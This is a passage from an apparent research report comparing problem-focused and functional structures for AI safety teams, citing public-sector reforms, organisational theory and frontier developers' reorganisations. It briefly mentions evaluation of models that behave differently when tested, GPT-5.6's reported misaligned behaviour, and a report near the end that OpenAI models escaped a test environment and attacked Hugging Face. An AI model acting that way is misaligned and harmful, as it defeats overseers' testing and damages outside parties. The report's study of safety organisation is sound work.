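In *Flere i arbeid og færre på trygd?*, a master's thesis that Aakvik supervised, Løvvik (2012) found much the same among first-generation immigrants. The reform had little effect on their chance of having a job and increased their chance of receiving benefits. At the pilot offices, their chance of having a job fell. Løvvik argues that the poor results may reflect a turbulent start rather than the reform's long-term effect.

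The staggered opening makes this the strongest test of a structure among the cases here. However, the government didn't randomise the order of opening, so the comparison could mislead if municipalities with better or worse prospects tended to go first. The reform also combined a merger with a move from specialist to generalist caseworkers. A biology unit at a frontier developer would keep its biologists, so any harm from Norway's move away from specialists is a poor guide to how such a unit would perform.

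The merger may not have changed much of the daily work either. *Implementering av Nav-reformen ved to lokale Nav-kontorer* (2014) draws on interviews at two of the new offices, where staff still largely divided the work as the old agencies had and thought their training was poor. If other offices were similar, the economists measured the disruption of a merger with little of the promised integration. Two offices are too few to tell whether others were similar, but they show that people can share a building and a manager and still work separately.

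The reform's results are still disputed twenty years later. *Norwegian benefits under scrutiny* (Moja Norwegia, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the government announced a review of whether NAV does its job effectively. Complaints about NAV include long processing times, but without a comparison we can't tell whether three separate agencies would have been quicker.

### One keyworker for each family in England

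England's Troubled Families Programme, which began in 2012, kept the existing agency structure. Families with several problems, such as crime, truancy and unemployment, had often dealt with a different official for each. *Improving families lives* describes how the programme gave each family a single keyworker, who supported the whole family and coordinated services around one plan. The programme also encouraged local services to share data.

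The government paid councils partly by results and announced that they had "turned around" nearly 99 percent of the families in the first phase. That figure had no comparison group, so it included families whose lives would have improved anyway. The independent *Troubled Families Evaluation National Impact Study*, published in 2016, compared families on the programme with similar families outside it on benefits, employment, education, child welfare and offending. It found no evidence of a significant effect on the programme's main aims.

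By then the government had started a second phase, with £920 million to help another 400,000 families, and had promised a more robust evaluation. The *National evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015 to 2020* linked records from several departments, covering 149 local authorities and more than a million people.

The evaluators used propensity score matching. They estimated how likely each family was to enter the programme, given its recorded history of offending, benefits, school attendance and so on. They then compared families in the programme with families outside it that had similar scores. If the records capture everything important that separates the two groups, later differences between them are the effect of the programme.

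This time the results were good. CYP Now reported in *Troubled Families Programme 'cuts number of children in care'* that the programme had reduced the number of children in care by up to a third and that fewer juveniles received custodial sentences. *Troubled Families* (Johnstone, 2019) put the estimated economic benefit at £2.28 for every £1 spent.

The second evaluation had far more data, but it depended on the same kind of matching as the first. Records don't show everything that leads a council to choose a family, such as a mother's willingness to accept help. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, praised the analysts but noted that the programme had no randomised trial or staggered start. The analysts also had to allow for Universal Credit, a large benefits reform introduced in the same period.

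The result on children in care also needs some caution, because councils both ran the programme and decided which children to take into care. Keyworkers may well have helped parents cope, but councils may also have become more willing to leave a child at home once a keyworker was visiting. That would reduce the number in care without making the child any safer.

It isn't clear why the two evaluations disagree. The programme may have improved, the first evaluators may have had too little data to detect a benefit, or the later matching may have missed a difference between the families. Both evaluations were of a new role, in which one keyworker was answerable for a family's problems across several agencies, without any of the agencies having to merge.

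### American intelligence and the case for joint centres

The argument for reorganising American intelligence came from its failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers, had an American visa, and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The agency did not put them on a watchlist until late August 2001. The FBI, which was responsible for finding them inside the country, began its search less than three weeks before the attacks.

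In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission compared government agencies to hospital specialists who order tests and prescribe drugs with no attending physician in charge. It objected that the government had organised intelligence around ways of collecting it, such as intercepting messages or recruiting informants, rather than around the agencies' joint mission. The Commission's main remedy was a National Counterterrorism Center, where people from different agencies would combine their information and plan operations together. It proposed similar centres for other subjects, including weapons proliferation.

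The diagnosis is persuasive, but the CIA already had problem-focused units, including a Counterterrorist Center set up in 1986 and a unit devoted to Osama bin Laden set up in 1996. Their specialists followed al-Qaeda closely, but the boundary between the CIA and the FBI remained, and important information didn't reach the FBI in time.

The new national centre did not prevent the next failure either. In November 2009 a Nigerian banker warned the American embassy about his son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit that Christmas. The Senate Intelligence Committee later listed fourteen points of failure across the government and found that the National Counterterrorism Center was not adequately organised for its job. One near miss doesn't show that the centre made things worse, especially since the attacks it helped to stop may be secret.

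In 2015 the CIA's director, John Brennan, applied the idea to most of the agency by creating ten mission centres, where analysts, operations officers and technical staff worked together. Only four covered subjects such as counterterrorism or weapons proliferation. The other six covered regions, which Gulick would have called division by place. The older directorates continued to recruit and train the specialists, so the agency became a matrix. Brennan's successors have changed the list of centres, for example by adding one for China in 2021. The CIA has not published figures showing whether the mission centres gave earlier or more accurate warnings.

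*Intelligence Failures* (2005), by the economist Luis Garicano and the judge Richard Posner, analyses the trade-offs. Centres organised by threat make it easier to combine clues from different sources, while agencies organised by method of collection gain more from specialisation. Closer integration also increases the risk of herding, in which analysts adopt each other's conclusions instead of relying on their own evidence. Garicano and Posner also had in mind a second intelligence failure, the mistaken belief that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction.

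Herding reduces the benefit of having a second team. Suppose two teams each have a 20 percent chance of missing a plot. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If shared assumptions lead them to always make the same mistake, the chance is 20 percent. But separate teams also produce more false alarms. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of raising one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent.

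In a frontier developer's biology unit, evaluators who sit beside the threat modellers will hear about new methods of attack sooner, but they may also be slower to question the modellers' assumptions. Garicano and Posner explain how a centre could help or harm, but they don't measure which effect is larger.

### What reorganising costs

A better structure is worth adopting only if its benefits outweigh the cost and disruption of reorganising. In *Making and Breaking Whitehall Departments* (2010), Anne White and Patrick Dunleavy estimated that a new British ministry cost about £15 million to set up in its first year, in addition to the output lost while staff adjusted to new managers and systems. They thought a department could take up to two years to settle down.

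Britain's National Audit Office found a similar average cost for a wider range of changes in *Reorganising Central Government* (2010). It counted more than 90 reorganisations of departments and their agencies between 2005 and 2009, and estimated that the 51 it examined cost about £15 million each. It also found that government was poor at identifying and securing the benefits it expected. Cost estimates like these leave out a good deal, since few organisations record the hours staff spend finding out who now does what.

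Reorganisation can also harm the people who depend on a service. Eurofound's *Public service merger stalls payment of unemployment benefits* (2009) describes computer problems and sickness absence at NAV during the merger, while people, most of whom had no other agency to turn to, waited weeks for their benefits.

Changing the method is usually cheaper. Eight of the police studies in Hinkle and colleagues' review estimated savings in money or officers' time. In Enfield, in north London, the police and council spent £231,000 on preventing burglary, mainly on gates for alleys, and estimated that this saved the police and the public £934,000. All eight estimates were favourable, but people running a project that failed to reduce crime would have had little reason to calculate its savings.

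The Whitehall cost figures don't transfer well to an AI company, which can regroup a few dozen people without new pay scales or a new headquarters. But it would still lose output during the change. If the people who test models spend two months learning new roles, the company may release a model in that time with less testing than it would otherwise have had.

### Method, structure or neither

The police experiments support the method, though its average effect is modest and results vary a lot between projects. The evidence for changing the structure is much weaker. Only in Norway could researchers compare a structural change against a control group, and they found no improvement in getting people back to work. They studied only the early years, so a later gain is possible. But the early years matter a great deal to a frontier developer, which may release several models before a reorganisation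 has settled.

A defender of problem-focused units could argue that staff won't keep using the method unless somebody gives them time for it and holds them responsible for the result. The evidence from Philadelphia and Atlanta gives this some support. But England made keyworkers responsible without merging their agencies, and an attending physician can take charge of a patient without moving every specialist into one department. A developer could similarly make one person answerable for biological misuse while the evaluators stay in the evaluation team. None of these studies shows whether moving the evaluators as well would achieve anything more.

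## When does grouping by problem coordinate work better than grouping by function?

The sociologist James Thompson argued in *Organizations in Action* (1967) that people whose work depends most on each other's should share a unit. He distinguished three degrees of dependence. Teams with pooled interdependence share a budget or a set of computers but don't need each other's results. With sequential interdependence, one team needs what another produces. With reciprocal interdependence, each team needs what the other produces, so the work goes back and forth between them.

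*The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists the claims in Thompson's book. According to Thompson, rational managers first put jobs with reciprocal interdependence in one unit, close together and with some autonomy. If there are no such jobs, they group those with sequential interdependence. They group similar jobs together only when neither kind of interdependence exists, because similar jobs are easy to run by common rules.

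Safety jobs that address the same danger are at least sequentially interdependent, since each uses the results of the one before. They become reciprocally interdependent when a filter fails its test and goes back to the engineers, or when monitoring staff have to correct the threat model. People who test for biological risk and people who test for hacking mostly have pooled interdependence, because they use the same testing software but don't need each other's results. Under Thompson's rule, the biology evaluator therefore belongs on the same team as the engineers who build the biology safeguards.

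Another of his propositions is that organisations that handle unique or custom tasks keep their specialists in functional groups for "housekeeping" and send them out to task forces for the actual work. A developer could use this as a compromise, treating each major release as a custom task and lending evaluators to a biology task force until the model ships. Which proposition fits depends partly on whether the danger needs attention all year or mainly around releases.

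Thompson described what rational organisations would do, but didn't measure whether those that followed his rule did better. His ranking also provides no way to weigh the number of connections against their strength, so a manager who finds thirty weak connections between similar jobs and ten strong ones between dissimilar jobs can't tell from it which set matters more.

### Counting the links

A small model makes the trade-off easier to see. It is an illustration with made-up inputs and isn't based on data from any company.

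Suppose a developer tracks P problems, or risk domains, and has F functions, with one job for each combination, so there are P × F jobs. Each job is linked to every other job on the same problem and every other job in the same function. Each problem has F jobs and therefore F(F−1)/2 links between them, so grouping staff by problem keeps PF(F−1)/2 links inside units. Grouping them by function keeps PF(P−1)/2.

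With four problems (biological and chemical misuse, cyberattack, AI self-improvement and harmful manipulation) and five functions (threat modelling, evaluation, safeguards, monitoring and incident response), grouping by problem keeps 40 links within teams (4 × 5 × 4/2), while grouping by function keeps 30 (5 × 4 × 3/2).

The links needn't be equally valuable. Let a be the value of keeping a link within a problem inside one unit, and b the value of doing the same for a link within a function. Problem units win when

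a × PF(F−1)/2 > b × PF(P−1)/2,

which simplifies to a(F−1) > b(P−1). In the example, this means 4a > 3b. Functional teams are better only if a link between two evaluators is worth more than a third again as much as a link between an evaluator and a safeguard engineer.

The result changes a good deal with the number of rows and columns.

| Problems | Functions | Links kept by problem units | Links kept by functional teams | Problem units win if |
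|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 45 | 18 | a > 0.4b |
| 4 | 5 | 40 | 30 | a > 0.75b |
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 225 | a > 2.25b |

The last row shows a drawback of following Sparrow's advice to define problems narrowly. If a developer split its four risk domains into ten specific routes to harm and gave each route a permanent unit, it would cut far more links between specialists in the same field than it kept between specialists in different fields.

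The formula also counts every possible link, including many that nobody uses. Incident responders may rarely need the safeguard engineers who work on a different part of the system. Suppose work on each problem passes from threat modelling to evaluation, safeguards, monitoring and incident response, then back to threat modelling. Each problem then has five links, or 20 in all. If all 30 functional links remain, grouping by problem works better only when a > 1.5b. But some of those 30 are probably unused too, since an expert on pathogens and an expert on network intrusion may have little to discuss. A company could replace these guesses with data by recording, for a month or two, who had to wait for whom and which misunderstandings led to repeated work.

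Links can also encourage the herding that Garicano and Posner feared in joint intelligence centres. In *Managing the Integration Problem in Concurrent Engineering*, McCord and Eppinger (1993) explain that when several cross-functional teams design parts of one product, the technical connections between the parts still need managing. All four problem units at an AI company would be working on the same model. If the biology unit trains it to refuse more questions about pathogens, the cyber unit's tests may then give different results.

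### Sixty people in twenty cells

Suppose the company in the example has 60 safety staff, three for each of its 20 jobs. They would form four units of 15 if grouped by problem, or five teams of 12 if grouped by function. An evaluator would have two fellow evaluators in the biology unit, compared with eleven in the functional team.

Splitting evaluators among problem units makes it harder to dedicate people to specialised work. A team of twelve evaluators can assign one person to study whether models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Four separate groups of three would need four such people, a third of the company's evaluators, or would have to share one, which partly recreates the functional team. The split would also make it harder to move people around. If early tests of a new model suggest a sharp rise in hacking ability, the head of a single evaluation team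 can put eight of the twelve on cyber for two weeks. The head of a cyber unit has only three evaluators and has to ask the other units for more.

The disadvantage of the functional team is that its evaluators know less about the danger. Only three of the twelve work on biology, and those three have fewer people nearby who can tell them that a test no longer resembles what an attacker would try. The biology unit has twelve people from other functions who might notice.

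Large developers can staff problem units more easily than small ones. With 200 staff, each cell would have ten people, and a biology unit with ten evaluators could probably support most of the specialities it needed. The formula a(F−1) > b(P−1) gives the same result for large and small developers because it does not include the number of staff.

### When messages go wrong

The link model treats coordination inside a unit as a benefit but does not specify what goes wrong outside it. Qian, Roland and Xu (2005) describe a mechanism in *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations*. An M-form company groups staff by product, so each division has its own engineering and sales, while a U-form company groups them by function.

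Their example is a company that makes two models of truck, each with an engine and a body. If engineers introduce a new transmission that requires a different engine, the truck won't run unless the engine is changed too. If the two models don't share a transmission, the company only loses some money. Similarly, in safety work, a filter that doesn't match the threat model may let an attacker through, while incompatible dashboards in two units are only wasteful.

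In the M-form, the manager of a division sees all the parts of one product and can match them. In the U-form, each functional manager sends a message to the top manager, who has to fit the parts together. Each message is correct with probability λ, so with m functions, all the messages are correct with probability λ^m. If λ is 0.9 and there are five functions, that is only 59 percent of the time. The number of functions makes no difference to the M-form, but each of its divisions has to learn to match the parts, while the U-form only has to learn this once. When a change is likely to succeed, more functions therefore favour grouping by product and more products favour grouping by function, as in the link model.

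Perfect matching inside a division is a generous assumption, because fifteen people with five different specialities can also misunderstand each other. If messages inside the division were right 95 percent of the time, all five would be right 77 percent of the time, which is still better than 59 percent but well below 100.

Qian and colleagues mainly study what happens when companies try new ideas that may fail. An M-form company can test an idea in one division and leave the other alone. If the idea is bad, the failure is limited to one division, and if it is good, the second division adopts it. A U-form company that changed only its engines would have to match the new engines with the old bodies, then match them again when the bodies changed. In their model, changing one part first is never worthwhile for a U-form company.

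The choice between the M-form and the U-form depends heavily on communication, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a successful idea adds as much per period as the whole company earned at the start, preparing both divisions costs that same amount, each future period counts for 10 percent less than the one before, and the divisions lose nothing by using different methods. With two products, two functions and perfect communication, the M-form does better with ideas that have between about a 10 and a 34 percent chance of working, and the U-form does better with anything more promising. Ideas with less than a 10 percent chance aren't worth trying under either form. But if each message is right only 90 percent of the time, the M-form does better with every idea worth trying. Accuracy must reach nearly 97 percent before the U-form does better with any idea, because a failed match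 loses a permanent gain, which is worth more than the duplicated preparation costs.

*Attribute coordination in organizations* presents a related model in which self-contained units do best when specialisation brings small gains, communication is poor or unexpected changes are likely. AI safety meets the last condition, since each new model can invalidate earlier assumptions. It less clearly meets the first, because good evaluators are scarce and learn a lot from each other.

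A biology unit could experiment with a new kind of filter, testing it with its own evaluators and monitoring the results with its own staff, while the cyber unit carried on as before. However, a functional safeguards team could probably do much the same by applying the filter only to questions about biology. In an appendix, Qian and colleagues consider this kind of trial, on one product across two functions, and find that it can be better than changing everything at once. They regard it as less realistic because the two products may share a production line and top managers have limited attention. A shared production line is a real obstacle in a truck factory but much less of one in software, so the M-form's advantage in experimentation is probably smaller at an AI company than in the model.

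Their evidence comes from much larger organisations. They treat the Soviet economy, which planners ran through specialised ministries, as a U-form and the Chinese economy, where regions handled most of their own production, as an M-form. Any change in Soviet grain production involved at least seven ministries, and when the leadership reformed farming in 1989, it did so across the whole country. In the late 1970s, China let a few of its more than 2,000 counties, in two provinces, try household farming. The share of rural households farming for themselves rose from about 14 percent in 1980 to about 80 percent by 1982. The Soviet Union did better in steel, where methods were well established. Its output rose from 14.5 million tons in 1947 to 102 million twenty years later, while China's rose from a similar level in 1969 to 61.6 million tons over the same length of time.

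This all fits the model, but the two countries differed in so many other ways that comparing them can do little more than illustrate it. Qian and colleagues also infer each reform's chance of success from the kind of industry; no one measured it.

Their model also assumes that every manager tries equally hard. Maskin, Qian and Xu (1997) drop that assumption in *Incentives, Scale Economies, and Organizational Form*. A top manager who sees poor results must judge whether a subordinate was careless or unlucky, which is easier if another subordinate faced similar luck. Divisions that do the same range of work for different products may be easier to compare than a sales department and a factory.

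Comparing unit heads helps more when luck affects their units similarly. If luck in two units has a correlation of 0.8, a comparison can remove 0.8², or 64 percent, of the variance that luck causes. With a correlation of 0.2, it removes only 4 percent. The heads of biology and cyber units would be hard to compare because their luck would often differ. A new model may improve greatly at hacking and hardly at all at laboratory work, for example. A developer might learn more by comparing its biology unit with another developer's, if both published comparable figures.

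### Research teams with two managers

Studies of real projects suggest that the authority of the project's leader matters more than whether specialists leave their departments. Larson and Gobeli compared 540 product-development projects on cost, schedule and technical performance. The projects used five structures, which run from purely functional to purely project-based:

- **Functional organisation:** each department does its part, and department heads coordinate.
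- **Functional matrix:** a project manager coordinates the work, but department heads have more authority.
- **Balanced matrix:** the two managers share authority roughly equally.
- **Project matrix:** the project manager has more authority, while specialists still belong to their departments.
- **Project team:** specialists leave their departments and work for the project manager.

Larson and Gobeli found little support for the two functional structures, in which department heads dominated. The balanced matrix and the project matrix compared well with separate teams, and managers recommended the project matrix more strongly than the separate team. *Significance of project management structure on development success* (Larson and Gobeli, 1989) analyses 546 projects and finds that those in the two functional structures did worse, even after allowing for other influences on success.

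This is the most direct evidence against purely functional organisation, but it doesn't show that a company needs to move everybody into problem units. In a project matrix, the evaluators stay in the evaluation department, but the person responsible for biology has more influence. The results could also reflect companies giving their most promising projects to strong leaders. The study's measures suit products better than safety, because a safety team that finishes late after finding something alarming has arguably done well.

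In *Project Performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix*, Katz and Allen (1981) looked more closely at who had influence over what. They collected questionnaires from more than 2,000 people on 201 project teams at two government laboratories, three non-profit firms and five companies. Response rates were between 82 and 96 percent. The analysis covers 104 projects in which at least a quarter of the members reported to both a project manager and a functional manager.

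Staff rated which manager had more influence, on a scale from 1 (the project manager dominates) to 7 (the functional manager dominates). Katz and Allen called a team balanced if its average fell between 3.5 and 4.5. Four or five senior managers, on average, then rated whether each project was performing above or below their expectations, on a five-point scale.

Influence was rarely balanced between functional and project managers. Functional managers had more influence over pay and promotion in almost 80 percent of the projects, while project managers controlled the details of the work in more than half. Teams did best when the two managers shared influence over internal matters (work, pay and staffing combined). Influence over staffing alone showed no relationship with performance.

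Teams did best when their project manager had more influence in the wider organisation than the functional manager did. They did worst when that influence was balanced, although Katz and Allen had expected balance to be best here too. Successful projects might have made their managers influential, so Katz and Allen looked separately at managers who had been on the project for less than two years and had had little time to earn a reputation from it.

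| Project manager's time on the project | Functional manager more influential | Equal influence | Project manager more influential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than two years | 3.22 | 3.07 | 3.56 |
| Two years or more | 3.45 | 3.35 | 3.74 |

The figures are average performance scores. The pattern is the same in both rows, which makes it less likely that success came first. But well-connected managers may still have picked better projects or staff. Senior managers may also have given generous ratings to teams whose leaders they knew and liked.

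The version of the study that Katz and Allen published in 1985 covered 86 teams from nine organisations and reached a slightly different conclusion. Teams performed best when the project manager had more influence in the organisation and the functional manager had more influence over technical details. That division would suit safety work quite well. The person responsible for biological risk would make the case to senior executives for staff and computing time, and the head of evaluation would decide whether a test was sound.

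But senior managers' expectations are a poor guide to whether a safety team is doing its job. Executives who want to release a model may rate an evaluation team highly because it finishes quickly and finds nothing. The results are better evidence about getting work done under two managers than about preventing harm.

### Faults in Windows Vista

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) tried to predict which of Windows Vista's program files would fail after release, a measure of performance that doesn't depend on managers' opinions. Vista had more than 50 million lines of code and several thousand developers.

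They described the organisation behind each file with eight measures, including the number of engineers who had edited it, the number of those who had since left the company, and the lowest level of the hierarchy at which a single manager's staff had made at least 75 percent of the edits. In an invented example, 32 engineers make 250 edits to a file, and people under one fairly junior manager make 190 of them. That is 76 percent, so the file has a clear owner close to the work. The 32 engineers also form 32 × 31/2 = 496 pairs, any of whom might misunderstand each other. The same formula counts the links between safety jobs.

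The organisational measures predicted failures better than measures of the code itself. About 86 percent of the files predicted to be prone to failure really were, and the predictions included about 84 percent of all such files. For predictions based on how much the code had changed, the figures were about 79 and 80 percent. The association is strong but doesn't establish the cause, since a difficult file may both attract more engineers and fail more often.

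Physical distance seems to have mattered less. In *Does distributed development affect software quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) compared Vista components whose developers worked together with components whose developers were spread over several sites, and found a negligible difference in failures. Thompson wanted people who depend on each other to be near each other as well as in the same unit, but nearness made little difference, at least for this software.

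Neither study compared functional teams with problem-focused ones, and ownership can be clear in both, whether a safeguards team owns all the filters or a biology unit owns the biology filter. But four filters usually share a lot of code, and if all four units edit it, it may end up with many contributors and no clear owner, conditions associated with failures in Vista. A developer that organises by problem might therefore keep one functional team for the shared software and let each unit decide what its own filter should catch.

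### How fast the knowledge changes

In *Organizational Structure, Information Technology and R&D Productivity*, Thomas Allen (1986), Katz's colleague at MIT, argues that specialists in fast-moving fields need to sit with other specialists. He starts from research showing that engineers keep up with their field far more by talking to colleagues than by reading. In one comparison of engineers who worked on identical problems at different organisations, the better performers got a larger share of their ideas from colleagues in their own organisation.

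Allen uses three quantities to decide where an engineer belongs. The first is dK/dt, the rate at which knowledge in the engineer's speciality changes. The second is the length of the engineer's assignment to the project. On a short project even someone in a fast-moving field won't fall far behind, but after several years away from other specialists they may. A high value of either favours keeping the engineer in a functional department. The third is how much the parts of the project depend on each other, and a high value favours moving people into a project team.

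Allen says companies usually did the opposite of what his framework recommends, leaving engineers in their departments for short projects and forming separate teams for long ones. He argues for the framework using research about communication, but he didn't test whether companies that followed it performed better.

In AI safety, the first two quantities favour functional grouping, at least for evaluators. Testing methods change as models change, and a test that separates dangerous systems from harmless ones stops being useful once every new system passes it. A biology unit is also permanent, so an evaluator who joins it has an open-ended assignment.

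But knowledge changes faster in some safety jobs than in others. The laboratory steps at which novices fail when they try to grow a pathogen probably change more slowly than the best way to get a model to reveal what it knows about those steps. Allen thought a company could use both forms at once, with some specialists in the project team and others in their departments. By his rule, the biologists who model threats could belong to the biology unit while evaluators and safeguard engineers stayed in their functional departments. In cybersecurity, where attackers constantly find new methods, even the threat modellers might need their own department.

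Rapid change also makes the jobs more dependent on each other, which favours grouping by problem. If users find a new way past a filter, the people who watch for misuse need to reach the people who repair the filter within a day. The better grouping depends on where useful news usually comes from. A functional team helps evaluators keep up if they learn mainly from other evaluators, while a problem unit helps if they learn mainly from what monitoring staff see in one area of misuse. *Organizing for Product Development* (Allen, 2001), a later version of the framework, also considers how much contact a team needs with its market. For a safety team, the nearest equivalent of a market is the people trying to misuse the model.

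Allen expected computers to help engineers coordinate a project more than learn a speciality. He thought engineers could easily share status reports by computer but would still have to talk to each other to understand new technology. He therefore predicted that functional organisation would suit more and more work. Much as he expected, evaluators and safeguard engineers in separate departments can now look at the same test results as soon as they arrive. His claim that engineers get little from documents looks weaker now that they can ask a language model to explain them.

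Long assignments also risk isolating a team. *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance* (Katz, 1980) studied 50 research and development groups and found that the longer members had worked together, the more cut off they became from important sources of information inside and outside the organisation. *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (Katz and Allen, 1980) describes a common belief among engineers that a stable group starts to think it has a monopoly on knowledge in its field. This can happen to functional teams too, but a biology unit could lose touch with developments in testing as well as with the rest of the company.

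Rotation would reduce the problem. An evaluator could spend six months in the biology unit around a major release, then return to the evaluation department with a better idea of what attackers try. But six months is short for someone who arrives knowing no biology, and the unit would be training a newcomer just as the release approached. The company could stagger the moves so that only one of the unit's three evaluators was new at any time. If a new evaluator arrived every six months, each would stay for about eighteen months.

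## How have frontier developers organised their safety teams?

Together, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta have used most of the designs described so far. The table lists the main publicly known changes since late 2023. Each change gave some safety staff a new manager, but only OpenAI's two changes to its Preparedness team are directly relevant to the choice between organising by function and by problem.

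| Date | Developer | Change | Did it regroup the staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Meta | Responsible AI staff move, mostly to generative AI | Yes, into other teams |
| April 2024 | Google | Responsible AI teams move from Google Research to DeepMind | Not as far as Google said |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Superalignment ends | Yes |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | AGI Readiness ends | Yes |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI | Several teams share the Preparedness work | Yes, by function |
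| February 2026 | OpenAI | Mission Alignment ends | Yes |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Sam Altman gives up direct oversight of safety and security | No sign of it |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Frontier Red Team joins the Anthropic Institute | No, the team moved whole |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Safety teams join research under one vice-president | Unclear |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI | Preparedness loses its head; leaders cover three dangers | Disputed |
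| September 2026 | Google | About 90 responsibility staff move to global affairs | No, they moved together |

### Teams for present and future models

In December 2023, OpenAI had three safety groups, Safety Systems, Preparedness and Superalignment, ordered roughly from present products to future systems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the responsibilities of Johannes Heidecke, who took over Safety Systems in 2024, included model alignment, evaluations for dangerous capabilities, and rule-based rewards, a training method that scores a model's answers against written rules. Preparedness also tested for dangerous capabilities. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, had set it up to evaluate models for catastrophic risks before release. No single group therefore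 had stable responsibility for capability evaluation.

Superalignment looked most like a problem-focused unit because it worked on one danger, losing control of AI that is more capable than the people supervising it. It was a research group, though, with no responsibility for monitoring or incident response. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power, but Obsolete, citing Fortune, says that the team never got the promised amount.

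OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, when the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike complained publicly that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). In August, Fortune (2024) published a former researcher's estimate that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, had fallen from about 30 to 16. If that is right, nearly half of these staff left while the company was changing its structure, so it is very hard to separate the effects of the departures from those of the restructuring.

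AGI Readiness worked on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for such AI. It ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage wrote that no frontier lab was ready, and gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. Part of the team's work went to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go, according to Fortune (2024). The team's work doesn't fit into any of the six columns, because the team mostly advised on the work in all of them and on what governments should do.

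OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in early 2026, when it had only seven employees. The team was probably not the successor to Superalignment, though some accounts call it that. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting the company's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Superalignment's job was to research how to control superhuman systems. OpenAI also still had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese, five months after disbanding Mission Alignment. The team's end is therefore weak evidence about how much alignment research the company was doing.

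When models improve quickly, a company that divides safety work by how far off the danger is has to keep moving problems from one team to the next, and someone has to notice when each problem becomes current. In 2023 misaligned models were largely a subject for the OpenAI team that studied future systems. In July 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 and said that it showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. Dividing by function or by problem avoids these handovers, because an evaluation team or a biology unit can keep its work as models improve.

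### Preparedness divided by function

Preparedness outlasted Superalignment but changed leaders often. OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning in July 2024, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over. Less than a year later, Candela left for a team working on healthcare applications. By then, OpenAI had divided the preparedness work by function.

The functional teams still met in the Safety Advisory Group, which decided which safeguards a model needed. Its chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had a one-year term because the company wanted to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. A committee like this can consider biology evaluation results and biology safeguards together, even if different teams are responsible for them.

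It is hard to tell how well the arrangement worked. A former employee told Obsolete that details about safety procedures had been "very siloed", and that it was never clear what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. One would expect this complaint about a functional organisation. But it comes from one anonymous person, who may have been describing the period when Preparedness was still a single team, before the work was spread out. Secrecy about a sensitive subject could produce the same experience under any structure.

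OpenAI later brought back the role of head of preparedness. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to prepare for severe risks and mitigate them. The company apparently thought someone should be responsible for the whole subject, though a committee and several functional teams already shared that responsibility.

### Safety joins research

In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. The Information reported that he wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres "at unprecedented scale". Even if the change did not affect anyone's daily work, a team that does not report directly to the chief executive has to get a disagreement past at least one other executive before it reaches him.

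The merger with research followed in July. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced it in a memo that Zeff saw and reported on for WIRED. The safety teams would report to Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, would be interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

Chen gave speed as the reason. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that there was much less time between releases, so the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to WIRED, he added that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

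In a hypothetical example, testing a model takes three weeks and fixing the problems found takes another three. If the company releases a model every six months, those six weeks are less than a quarter of the cycle. If it releases one every eight weeks, only two weeks are left for everything else. Safety staff involved during training might find problems earlier, when they are easier to fix.

This is a case for bringing safety staff closer to the people who train models. Chen's premise also lends some support to problem-focused units. Suppose work on one danger passes between functional teams four times before a release, and each handover takes two working days. Those eight days are about 6 percent of a six-month cycle but 20 percent of an eight-week one. If a biology unit could cut each handover to an hour or two, the saving would matter much more in the shorter cycle.

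Gizmodo's generous interpretation of the merger was that where a developer needs safety work may keep changing as it learns how to build its products. The less generous interpretation was that coordination was an excuse for trimming safety procedures to release products faster, but Gizmodo found no direct evidence for this. Critics also argue that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a launch, which is a separate question from whether it coordinates better.

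Many people also left around the time of the merger. Heidecke, Agarwal and Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, left within a few weeks of each other. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cites a further WIRED report that the teams responsible for aligning the company's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation. If coordination got worse that summer, the loss of people who knew how everything fitted together would explain it at least as well as the new reporting line.

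### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The timing attracted attention because OpenAI models had escaped a test environment a few weeks earlier and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Other outlets repeated the story, including CTech in *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

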